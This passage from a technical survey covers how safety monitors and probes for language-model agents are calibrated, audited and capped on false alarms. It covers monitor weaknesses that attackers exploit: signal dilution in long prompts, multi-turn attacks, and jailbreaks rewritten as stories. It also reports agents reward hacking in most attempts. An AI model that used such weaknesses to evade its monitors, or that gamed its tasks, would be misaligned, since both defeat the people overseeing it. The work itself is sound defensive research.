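| Restart from scratch | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | 58% | +0.2 points |
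| Restart with earlier edits available | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | 23% | +5.2 points |

The alarms were the same in both rows, and 59% of them were correct. That accuracy barely justified a restart from scratch but easily justified a restart with the edits. The improvement came mostly after false alarms, when an agent that had been on the right track could resume its old work. But restarting with the edits increased the total number of tokens by 44%, compared with 18% for restarting from scratch, so an operator has to decide whether five more solved problems in 100 are worth the computation.

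Even the best action may help only some of the cases that are equally likely to fail. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) returned agents to the same point in an ALFWorld task and tried each available action from there. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over to an expert was best in 46%, and giving up was best in 48% because the task was already lost. Recalibrating the scores cannot separate these two groups.

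The researchers therefore trained a controller on the results of each action instead of on whether the agent would fail. They tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 available to take over. Handing over whenever failure seemed likely sent 48% of tasks to GPT-5.4 and solved 37% overall. The new controller sent 35% and solved 45%. Its benefits were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was for the same model to check its own answer. The method is similar to Pona and colleagues' second probe, which predicts how much an expert would improve a verdict.

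### Resetting a robot

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to simulated robot arms, whose control models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. During each attempt, the researchers saved the complete state of the robot and its control model every 8 or 10 steps. They could then restore any saved state and compare letting the robot continue with having it first follow a fixed recovery routine, such as releasing the object and pulling back. They did 128,340 of these runs, repeating each option at least four times to reduce the effect of chance.

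One robot, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 attempts in the main test. Only 14 of those attempts had a saved moment from which continuing had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. Adding the recovery routine raised that number to 34. The routine made recovery less likely with deliberately weakened versions of the same robot, so whether it helped depended on which version it interrupted.

The third option was to stop and reset, which means abandoning the attempt and starting the task again. The researchers calculated its cost from the timing of attempts and alarms. With one reset as the unit of cost, resetting beats never intervening if the false alarm rate is below

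f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [a × k × (T − s)] / (D + C)

The terms are as follows:

- p / (1 − p) is the number of failing attempts for each successful one.
- a is the share of failing attempts that raise an alarm.
- k × (T − s) is the time a correct alarm saves. A failing attempt lasts T steps, the alarm comes at step s, and each step costs k.
- D is the cost of a needless reset, minus the time the interrupted attempt would still have needed.
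- C is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor.

The numerator contains only time because a failed attempt ends in a reset anyway. The denominator is much larger because a false alarm adds a reset and another full attempt. One of the monitors raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. With OpenVLA-OFT, p was 13.7%, so there were 0.159 failures per success. The monitor caught 87.9% of failures and saved 87 steps on each, worth 0.090 resets. D was 0.944 and C was 0.297, so

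f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241 ≈ 1.0%

The monitor's false alarm rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms added 0.084 resets per completed task to what would otherwise have been 0.297. Even an ideal detector that caught every failure at the first step would need a false alarm rate below 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on which of the two robots it monitored, for acting on its alarms to help.

The researchers also judged real monitors by three versions of AUROC and two measures that take timing into account. Across 15 combinations of a monitor and a test set, the monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on these five measures, but none of the 15 reliably had a lower cost than never intervening. Passing on cost required a clear statistical advantage, so a monitor that failed did not necessarily do harm. One monitor lowered the estimated cost in three of six tests with weakened robots, which failed more often.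 The five measures and the cost results disagree partly because every failure ran to the limit of 220 steps, so counting steps alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When one monitor had to rely on early steps, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

Blocking a text answer is like a reset because it can discard a sound attempt and force someone to start again. The comparison best fits a coding agent that a monitor stops hours into a task, but it fits triage poorly because the consequences of failure differ. The robots' failures were all timeouts, so a correct alarm from an ideal detector saved about 0.23 resets, while a false one wasted 1.24, which puts the threshold B/(B + L) at 85%. If preventing a failure saved 10 resets, the threshold would be 11%. A missed allergic reaction is far worse than a needless call from a nurse, so the limit of 2% to 3% does not carry over to a clinic,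 although the reasoning behind the formula does.

Resetting a robot gives it a fresh attempt that usually succeeds, but a language model may repeat its mistake when a patient asks the same question again. The model's mistake may also go unnoticed. A robot has visibly failed when it times out, whereas a patient may believe a false reassurance until she becomes seriously ill.

### Changing a short stretch of an answer

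An intervention can also change part of an answer while the model is writing it. Steering a model throughout its answer often does harm, as the attempts to repair Qwen's triage answers showed. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), constant steering corrected a medical model's answers to 39 of 300 questions but made 63 correct answers wrong. Using a probe to decide when to steer brought the net effect to about zero, but the probe was hardly selective, and one version flagged low confidence on 93% of tokens.

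Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a more selective system, SingProbe-Med, for a medical model with 100 billion parameters. At each token, a probe estimates four things from the model's activations: whether the text makes a medical claim that matters, whether the answer is heading towards a harmful conclusion, whether an error is likely within 32 tokens, and whether one has just appeared. When these scores are high enough, a second version of the model, trained to give dangerous medical advice, helps to choose the next tokens:

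adjusted logit = (1 + α) × original logit − α × risky logit

Suppose the original model gives "twice" a logit of 5.0 and "once" 4.8 in a sentence about dosage, while the risky version gives them 6.0 and 4.5. With α at 3, the adjusted logits are 2.0 and 5.7, so "once" now ranks higher. Only tokens that the original model ranks highly are eligible, which prevents the risky version from introducing strange words. The intervention can continue until the system ends it, or stop after at most 64 tokens.

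| Result | No token limit | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that became safe | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Errors that became safe or uncertain | 25.0% | 24.3% |
| Safe answers that became erroneous or uncertain | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Nearly all the benefit remains with the 64-token limit. Ant Group estimates that an answer takes about 39 seconds with the limit, 37 with the original model, and 61 when both versions run throughout.

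The recovery rate is still low. If r is 11.7% and d is 2.5%, and we ignore answers that were uncertain to begin with, the intervention increases the number of safe answers only when more than about 18% would otherwise be wrong. If 50 answers in 1,000 were wrong, it would make about 6 of them safe and spoil about 24 of the 950 safe ones. The intervention could still be worthwhile if a repaired error prevents serious harm and most of the spoiled answers become uncertain rather than wrong.

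More selective alarms would improve the trade-off. The published rates imply that the system intervened on about 83% of erroneous answers and 27% of safe ones. On ordinary requests, it intervened on 4.7% of questions in HealthBench, a general health benchmark, and on none in the five other benchmarks, covering mathematics, writing and following instructions. Constant intervention lowered the model's average score on two mathematics competitions from 66.7% to 60.0%, while the selective version left it unchanged.

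### Early and late alarms

A monitor that waits longer before raising an alarm has more evidence but less chance of saving the task. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 tasks would fail. An early alarm catches 80 of them and saves 72, but also interrupts 300 tasks that would have succeeded. A late alarm catches the same 80 with only 20 false alarms, but saves only 32. The early alarm therefore saves 40 more tasks and raises 280 more false alarms. It is the better choice if saving one task is worth more than avoiding seven false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold probability below 12.5%. A clinic worried about missed emergencies should therefore act earlier than a company trying to save computing time.

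There is good evidence that early signals are weak. Ant Group took the openings of answers, before anything unsafe had appeared, and had the model complete each one eight times. For the openings with the highest risk scores, 43% of completions became unsafe, compared with about 2% for those with the lowest. The score helped predict unsafe completions, but blocking every opening in the top group would have stopped more safe completions than unsafe ones.

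Waiting to interrupt can reduce harm, but it can also remove the benefit. Allowing interruptions only after the fifth step made them less harmful to Qwen on HotPotQA, where it usually succeeded. On ALFWorld, where it usually failed, the same delay removed the benefit, and undoing late actions lowered Qwen's score from 5.8% unaided to 4.3%. Wang and colleagues' monitor raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, and after an alarm their system lets the agent finish its current series of edits before restarting. Stopping immediately spoiled 19% of the sound runs that the monitor flagged, and waiting reduced this to 9%.

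In the 14 OpenVLA-OFT failures that continuing could have rescued, the last chance to rescue the run typically came at step 44 of 220. The monitor that checked for a lack of progress raised correct alarms at step 133 on average. This delay is weaker evidence against the monitor than it seems, because alarms at random times would also have come too late in about 73% of rescuable failures. With SingProbe-Med, 55% of the first interventions on harmful answers came by the time an error became recognisable.

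A text system can avoid much of this trade-off by finishing the answer and scoring all of it before showing it to anyone. The alarm can then use the whole answer as evidence, and all of it can still be changed. This delays the answer for every user, and an agent that sends emails or deletes files as it works must be checked before it finishes.

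## Counting alarms and limiting false ones

A monitor that checks an agent before every action may score a single task dozens of times, and each score could trigger a false alarm. The operator therefore has to decide what counts as one alarm before choosing a score threshold. If an alarm stops the whole task, a second alarm on that task has no further effect, so alarms are counted per task. If each alarm sends one action to a reviewer, alarms are counted per action.

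### How false alarms add up

Suppose a harmless task has n steps, and each step has a probability p of raising a false alarm. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows the result when p is 5%, with the lowest and highest possible rates when the steps are not independent.

| Steps in the task | Independent steps | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
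|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5% | 50% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 5% | 100% |

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. A security engineer who asks an agent to test a company's passwords may trigger a false alarm at every step, while most other users never trigger one. If p is the false-alarm rate per step and each task has n steps, Gao shows that the share of tasks with at least one false alarm lies between p and n × p (up to 100%), however the steps depend on each other. It is p if the same tasks raise false alarms at every step, and n × p if no task raises more than one. An evaluator therefore cannot find the rate per task by labelling more steps without also recording which steps belong to the same task.

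Confusing the false positive rate per step with the rate per task can reverse a decision. Suppose 4% of ten-step tasks are hazardous, a monitor catches 80% of those, and the threshold probability t is 10%. If the false positive rate is 5% per task, the net benefit is 27 caught hazards per 1,000 tasks. If it is 5% per step and the steps are independent, 40.1% of harmless tasks raise an alarm, and the net benefit is −11.

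The simplest remedy is to score each task by its highest-scoring step and choose the threshold from those task scores. This method counts correct alarms by task too. A long task also gives the monitor more chances to catch a hazard, but often not many more, because a task of twenty actions may contain only one dangerous one.

### Capping false alarms instead of pricing them

Many evaluators fix the highest false positive rate they will tolerate, say 5% of harmless tasks, and catch as many hazards as they can within it. This way, they don't have to quantify how bad each error is. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification, because Neyman and Pearson's hypothesis tests work the same way. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) defends it for medical screening, where some consequences of an error, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify.

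The tolerable false-alarm rate may be far below 5%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an earlier version of Anthropic's filters refused 0.38% of production traffic, and even that rate limited its use.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives a cancer example in which the cap applies to the more serious error, telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy. Designers of monitors usually do the opposite and cap false alarms, the less serious error. A cap on false alarms sets no minimum for detection, so a monitor can stay under it and still catch almost nothing.

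A cap also implies an exchange rate between false alarms and caught hazards, even if nobody states one. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) as the score threshold falls. Suppose a slightly lower threshold raises the two rates by ΔTPR and ΔFPR. With a base rate π, it adds π × ΔTPR caught hazards per case and (1 − π) × ΔFPR false alarms. Net benefit stops rising when the two balance:

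π × ΔTPR = (1 − π) × ΔFPR × t/(1 − t)

At the best threshold, the slope of the curve is therefore

ΔTPR / ΔFPR = (1 − π)/π × t/(1 − t)

Rousson and Zumbrunn derive this with calculus. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* credits the rule to Metz and uses it to choose cut-offs for a test of liver scarring. Someone who has used a cap to choose a point on the curve can also read off the slope there and solve the equation for t.

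The 1,000 invented messages from the calibration example, of which 60 are hazards, show how.

| Act on scores of at least | Hazards caught | False alarms | False positive rate | False alarms per extra hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 30 | 3.2% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 70 | 7.4% | 4 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 124 | 13.2% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 229 | 24.4% | 21 |

With a cap of 10%, the clinic would use a score threshold of 0.6. At that threshold, the clinic accepts four false alarms for each extra hazard caught but not nine, so it acts as if t were between 10% and 20%. A nurse who thinks catching one hazard is worth 19 false alarms should object, because a threshold of 0.4 would catch six more hazards.

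If hazards were ten times rarer, the same cap would lead to the same score threshold, but lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 would add about 42 false alarms for each extra hazard caught, instead of four. The clinic's exchange rate between false alarms and caught hazards would change tenfold without anyone deciding that it should. A cap also encourages the operator to use the whole allowance, even when the last alarms are almost all false. Anyone who sets a cap should therefore work out the exchange rate at the chosen threshold and ask whether they would defend it.

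A cap on the false positive rate works better when reviewers have a fixed amount of time. If a team can read 50 of 10,000 sessions a day and hazards are rare, there is no use in allowing a false positive rate above about 0.5%, however bad a miss is, because nobody would read the extra alarms. Strictly, the limit applies to all alarms, including correct ones. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers show how to calculate the net benefit a model can achieve under such a limit.

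Caps on false alarms also help when people disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. Doctors and patients who disagree about this may still agree that no more than one harmless message in 20 should set off an alarm. An outsider can check whether the monitor stays within that limit by labelling a sample of messages.

### Certifying a cap

Setting the threshold at the score that 5% of held-out harmless cases exceed does not reliably enforce a 5% cap on the false positive rate. Tong and colleagues simulated this on 1,000 datasets, and only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false positive rate below 5%. The threshold is too low whenever the held-out cases happen to have lower scores than usual, which is about as likely as their having higher scores.

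Their solution is to rank the held-out scores and leave a margin for luck. Start with the strictest choice, a threshold at the highest score among n harmless tasks. Now imagine the score that exactly 5% of all harmless tasks exceed. The threshold breaks the cap only if it falls below that score, and this can happen only if all n held-out tasks did too. Each has a 95% chance of doing so. If the tasks are independent, the chance of breaking the cap is

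0.95^n

If a monitor raises false alarms on 5% of harmless tasks, the chance that it raises none is 5.1% over 58 independent tasks and 4.8% over 59. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks with no false alarms. The minimum is 29 tasks for a 10% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

A larger sample allows a lower threshold. If the threshold is the r-th highest score and the cap is α, the chance of breaking the cap is the chance that fewer than r of the n tasks belong to the top α of all harmless tasks:

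Σ (n choose j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j), for j from 0 to r − 1

With a 5% cap on false alarms, the second-highest score is a safe enough threshold once there are 93 tasks. With 372 tasks, the evaluator can use the twelfth-highest score, so 11 tasks (3.0%) score above the threshold. The evaluator needs the gap between 3% and 5% to be confident that the true false-alarm rate is within the cap, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows.

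The tasks must be independent, so fifty-nine steps from six tasks count as only six cases. This is another reason to settle the alarm unit first. The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble the held-out ones, and it does not estimate how many hazards the monitor will catch.

### Limiting the average rate

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a weaker guarantee that needs fewer cases. For false alarms, the method takes the lowest bar for an alarm that satisfies

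(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of false alarms among n held-out harmless cases. The added 1 treats the next case as a false alarm, which is the worst it could be. If the next case is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely, it is no more likely than any of them to be a false alarm. Its chance of being one is therefore at most α.

With 100 harmless cases and a 5% cap on the false-alarm rate, this method allows four false alarms among those cases, while the certified threshold allows one. It needs at least 19 cases to set a threshold, compared with 59 for the certified threshold. But as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states, the guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. An operator calibrates once and then keeps using the resulting threshold. With 100 cases and four allowed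 false alarms, the true false-alarm rate would exceed 5% for about 44% of calibration sets.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both kinds of guarantee on monitors that read a model's output as it appears. After each step, a separate verifier model scores the output's safety, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. They count at most one alarm per output, so their cap already allows for accumulation across its steps. The cap does not cover a task that needs several outputs unless the operator calibrates on whole tasks.

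The rival method, e-valuator, uses the whole history of scores. It estimates how many times more likely that history is in a failing output than in a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio passes 1/α, where α is the cap on the false-alarm rate. For a 5% cap, the threshold is 20. If the ratio were exact, a successful output would have at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm, no matter how long it ran. But the ratio is an estimate, and this version of e-valuator exceeded caps of 5% and 10% on mathematics problems solved by the small model Mistral-7B. The simple thresholds stayed within their caps and raised alarms earlier.

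The share of bad outputs caught depended mainly on the verifier. According to the news summary *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, the version with the average guarantee caught about 80% of Mistral's wrong solutions at a cap of 20%. At the same cap, it caught 99.5% of harmful answers in a dataset for which the researchers had a specially trained verifier. With a general-purpose verifier, it caught only 32% in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, compared with 54% for e-valuator. Using the model's own confidence in its words instead of a verifier required no extra computation, but it caught fewer errors. At a cap of 30%, detection of Mistral's errors fell from over 90% to about 50%.

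Schirmer and colleagues' method can also cap misses instead of false alarms, which suits a clinic that cares most about missed emergencies. The calculation is the same, except that n counts hazards. Qwen missed only nine hazards among the real patient messages, so the lowest miss rate the method could guarantee from them, even on average, is 1 in 10. A low cap on misses also causes many false alarms, as the researchers found on the mathematics problems.

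### An audit of four settings

Gao asked whether probes with high AUROCs still work once an evaluator fixes the alarm unit and certifies a cap. The audit covers four settings:

- McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes requests, with one alarm per request.
- Requests that a small Llama model may refuse, scored before it replies.
- AgentDojo, a test in which a tool's output contains hidden instructions from an attacker. The monitor predicts whether a Qwen agent will carry them out, and one alarm covers ten attempts at the same case.
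- ST-WebAgentBench, in which an agent works with customer-management software and may fail its task. One alarm covers all the runs based on the same task template.

In each setting, Gao compared a text monitor, an activation monitor and one that combines them, with thresholds certified at 95% confidence.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% cap | Detected, 5% cap | False alarms, 10% cap | Detected, 10% cap |
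|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo, last token's activations | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | none set | none set | none set | none set |

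The first two monitors missed a quarter to a third of their targets despite excellent AUROCs. For high-stakes requests, this was partly because the calibration set had only 69 harmless requests. The 5% threshold therefore had to be the highest score among them, and the monitor flagged far fewer than 5% of harmless requests. More calibration data would probably have raised detection. The refusal probe had 372 harmless requests. Even without a margin for chance variation, its activation monitor caught only 75% of its targets at the 5% setting, so the main problem was that target and harmless requests had overlapping scores.

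The AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 hazardous cases at the 5% setting. Its AUROC compares single attempts, but the alarm policy uses the highest score from ten. The other two monitors exceeded the 10% cap, raising false alarms on 14 and 15 of 75 cases. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time, so the two sets almost certainly differed.

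The alarm unit made a large difference here. At the 5% setting, the text monitor's detection rate was 36% with one attempt per case and 5% with ten. At the 10% setting, the one-attempt rate ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used. The samples are too small to show which unit is better, but a result for one unit does not carry over to another.

In ST-WebAgentBench, the calibration set had only 23 independent harmless templates, fewer than the 29 needed to certify even a 10% cap on the false positive rate. The monitor therefore had no certified threshold and raised no alarms, so its false positive rate was zero regardless of how accurate its scores were. An evaluator who counted the test's 2,237 scored steps as independent cases could easily have overlooked the shortage of templates.

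At the 5% cap, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection of high-stakes requests by 26 points and of refusals by 11. In AgentDojo, activations did not improve on the text monitor at either cap.

Gao also retrained the refusal probe to do well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell. A similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered detection from 72% to 57%. Gao had already seen the test results, so the first outcome only illustrates how AUROC and usefulness can move in opposite directions.

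None of the monitors met Gao's standard for a valid alarm policy, which included catching at least 80% of hazards at both caps. The 80% figure isn't based on the harm that errors cause. The audit measured neither the burden of reviews and wrongful blocks nor the benefit of acting on an alarm, so it cannot show whether a monitor is worth running. If the combined monitor for high-stakes requests, at the 5% setting, targeted a hazard with a base rate of 4%, it would catch 26 of the 40 hazards in 1,000 cases, with about six false alarms. For a clinic with a threshold of 10%, the net benefit would be 25 out of a possible 40, which is very good.

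The evidence also has limits. Gao analysed the first two settings after earlier results were known. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo had 38 hazardous cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance. The four settings are not a random sample of monitors, so nobody can infer from them how often such policies fail.

### Sessions, chunks and attackers' goals

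A detection rate can mislead if detections and false alarms are counted in different units. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built to detect cyberattacks carried out with its Beam model. The probe is a small recurrent network that updates a running summary of the session as it scores each token. To create training data, a language model divided recorded sessions into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled over a million chunks.

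Alfano and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in their validation data, because one false alarm can interrupt a whole session. But their headline result is the share of harmful chunks flagged, which was 93.1% for the probe and 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model reading the text.

| Share flagged in the test, 5% setting | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
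| Harmless chunks | 10.83% | 7.21% |
| Harmful sessions | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions | 5.44% | 5.85% |

The probe leads by 20 points per chunk but by only 1.5 points per session. An operator who ends the session at the first alarm would therefore gain little from the probe's better detection at this setting, though the probe still led by 15 points at the 1% setting. The chunk figures matter more to an operator who blocks single replies and lets the session continue, but that operator would also block more harmless chunks.

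The probe flagged a larger share of harmless chunks than of harmless sessions because many harmless chunks came from harmful sessions, where it flagged 21.0% of them. In wholly harmless sessions, it flagged 0.80% of chunks. These rates imply that about half of all harmless chunks came from harmful sessions. Some of the apparent false alarms in harmful sessions may be correct, since the researchers examined the flagged chunks and found that many seemed harmful. A false alarm also does less damage when it interrupts an attacker than when it interrupts an innocent engineer.

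In the same figures, clustering reduced the share of harmless sessions with a false alarm. Harmless sessions averaged about 13 chunks. If every session had been that long and the false alarms independent, about 10% of sessions would have had at least one. The actual rate was about half that, partly because the false alarms clustered, with roughly 370 in 188 sessions.

Counting detections by session hides late alarms, because a session counts as detected no matter when the first alarm comes. The probe raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865 of 2,828 harmful sessions (66%). In another 795 (28%), the first alarm came later, when the model might already have helped the attacker.

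Misses accumulate too, because an attacker can keep trying. The researchers replayed recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan, so Shade had no chance to adapt to the probe. The probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%, a reduction of 93%. It reduced the number of goals on which Shade had at least one undetected success from 77 of 88 to 16, a reduction of 79%. The per-goal figure is the better measure if one success is enough to cause the harm.

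When attacks are rare, a 5% cap can allow too many false alarms for each extra attack caught. In the test, 45% of sessions were harmful. If only one in 1,000 is harmful in use and the test's error rates still apply, moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting would catch 139 more harmful sessions in a million and add about 44,600 false alarms, or about 320 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile only if t is below about 0.3%. An operator who escalates flagged sessions to a second monitor that takes little compute might accept the extra false alarms, but one who ends sessions outright probably should not.

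The cap on false alarms held only on average. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from Reflection AI's simulated attacks, 6.9% of those from real deployments and 19% of the few supplied by Gray Swan. In a separate set of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, it flagged 0.56%.

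## When deployment differs from the cases the probe was tested on

The third premise of the argument for overriding is that the probability inferred from a probe's score remains accurate in deployment. A model turns text x into activations h = f(x), and the probe estimates the chance of a hazard from h. That estimate can become inaccurate if the texts, the relationship between activations and hazards, or the model f changes.

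The most familiar problem is new kinds of input. For example, if patients start pasting their full medical records into messages, the probe has to score texts far longer than any in its training data.

The same activations can indicate a hazard at one time and not at another, because the correct label for a text can change. If a regulator withdraws a drug, a question about the next dose becomes a hazard, although the model computes the same activations for it as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, excluded successive releases of Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, from their main comparison of model updates because the list of hazards had changed along with the model. A probe that relies on the wrong cue has a similar problem. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, describe earlier probes that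 scored above 98% on malicious requests like those in their training data, but relied on trigger words and stock phrasing and failed on other datasets. A word like "exploit" may appear in attacks in one dataset and in routine security work in another.

Finally, a supplier may replace the clinic's model with a newer version. The probe then applies its old weights to activations that no longer represent quite the same things.

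If only the base rate changes, the problem is easier to handle, because correcting for prior odds requires only the new rate. A monitor can also become less reliable when attackers try to evade it or when training rewards a model for passing it.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues designed their study of cyberattack probes around changes in the inputs. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three datasets, and some kinds of prompt appeared only in the test set.

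| Kind of prompt | Training | Choosing the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn conversations, harmless and harmful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, harmless and harmful | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks and attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes |

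Even the short, ordinary prompts came from different sources, with the training prompts taken from one Google product and the rest from another. The researchers chose thresholds using prompts unrelated to coding, then tested those thresholds on coding prompts. They made long prompts by surrounding a request with code from public repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

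| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
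| Highest-token probe | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 41.8% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens, which dilutes the attack's signal. Suppose a 100-token attack scores 5 on every token and the rest of a 900,000-token prompt scores −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack. On long prompts, this probe raised no alarm on 99.1% of attacks and 99.5% of harmless prompts, so the lack of an alarm was almost no evidence of safety. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but this did not help enough on long prompts.

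Taking the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average solves the dilution problem, but long prompts then give the probe more chances of a false alarm, just as long tasks do. The highest-token probe in the table flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82.1% of long harmless ones.

The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so an attack stands out but a single odd token has less influence. Trained without any long prompts, it missed only 3.0% of long attacks. Adding long prompts to the training data of an ordinary attention probe also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations for such prompts do not fit in the processors' memory. On public datasets with no such shift between training and test data, ordinary attention probes did about as well as the best new designs, so the new designs help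 mainly with long inputs.

Multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remained difficult for the probes. The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns, perhaps partly because the training data contained only 41 such attacks. A linear probe with a running average missed 5.4%, but it flagged 75% of harmless security conversations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the rolling-window probe missed 42.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

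They also could not tell from the validation data which version of a probe would perform best on new inputs. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but another of the 100 often did much better on the test. A clinic that uses last year's messages to choose between two probes has the same difficulty.

### From synthetic examples to real cases

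Sometimes a developer has no real examples of hazards to train a probe on. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on prompts that GPT-4o had written in varied tones, lengths and languages. They removed prompts that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from words such as "trivial". Then they tested the probes on six existing datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The probes still ranked high-stakes cases above low-stakes ones well, but at a false positive rate of 1% they detected only about 43% of the high-stakes cases. Real traffic may be harder, because the researchers discarded ambiguous test cases. GPT-4o also labelled the test cases, so part of the success may reflect how it classifies stakes, although manual checks of some labels agreed closely with it.

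Training the probes further on 32 real, labelled cases from the same source as the test cases improved their performance considerably, and with more cases they outperformed a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real cases. But half of the added cases were high-stakes. If only 1% of a clinic's messages were hazardous, it would have to label about 1,600 random messages to find the 16 hazards needed for a similar set of 32.

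David and Fomin tested whether probes detect malicious requests from datasets the probes were not trained on. They used 13 benchmarks and three open models, holding out one dataset at a time. They also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system then deletes the instruction so that it does not affect the answer. Instructions to classify the input as malicious or benign raised AUROC by up to 4 points on average, and using the labels "A" and "B" worked about as well. An instruction to read the message carefully barely changed Llama's average AUROC, but on one dataset AUROC fell from 83 to 63.

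Another test of transfer concerns reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the measure of success without properly doing the task. The interpretability company Goodfire looked for an internal signal of this by comparing average activations on simple synthetic coding examples. Internet passages that strongly activated the signal included one about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, which suggests that the signal reflects gaming a measure in general, not just a quirk of the code. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that the resulting probes worked well beyond their training data and caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' reasoning.

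Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three open models and three benchmarks. When hacking is that common, almost any alarm that does better than chance is likely to be right, which would not be true where hacking is rare. Very high rates also leave few honest attempts for measuring false alarms. At 96%, a thousand attempts include only 40 honest ones, fewer than the 59 needed to certify that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

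Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause training runs and to find broken tasks that encourage hacking. If developers fix those tasks, hacking will become less common, and the original threshold may no longer justify pausing a run. Goodfire's examples of hacking range from reasoning about hidden tests to copying a solution from memory, and pausing a run may be worthwhile for only some of them.

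### When the monitored model changes

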